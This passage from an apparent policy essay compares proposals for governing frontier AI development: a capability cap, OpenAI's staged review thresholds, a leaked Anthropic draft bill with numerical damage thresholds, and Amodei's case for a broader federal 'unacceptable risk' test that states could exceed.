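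Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. That is much longer than the waiting period would achieve, though their estimate is no more certain than Lifland's. The cap also avoids a single moment of crisis. A worried regulator could lower it from 15 percent to 10, then raise it again if the worry proved unfounded. But the regulator could loosen the cap as easily as tighten it, and companies would lobby over every percentage point. The auditor matters because companies could also relabel capability research as something else.

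OpenAI instead uses successive thresholds, with separate reviews before staff use and before release, so the company can hold a questionable model at one stage and keep studying it. This allows a graded response without a long halt. However, the thresholds bind only OpenAI, and the company decides when a model has passed.

Shared rules would eventually need a government that can stop a company, and how that power is worded matters as much as whether it exists. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill written by Anthropic. Under the draft, a model could be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after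 a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to change it.

A numerical test of this kind limits arbitrary decisions, but it can also keep officials from acting when they are convinced that a model is dangerous. They might be unable to show that the damage would come to $1 billion instead of $600 million. Under the broader test in Amodei's November essay, the government could block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public was "unacceptable." It would have to follow a well-defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring AI risk is so weak.

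Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and quotes him as adding that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. This would make a national rule less rigid. If Congress set the waiting period too short, California could lengthen it without waiting for Congress. And a company that knew the minimum was too low for its newest model could not defend itself in court merely by showing that it had waited as long as the law required.
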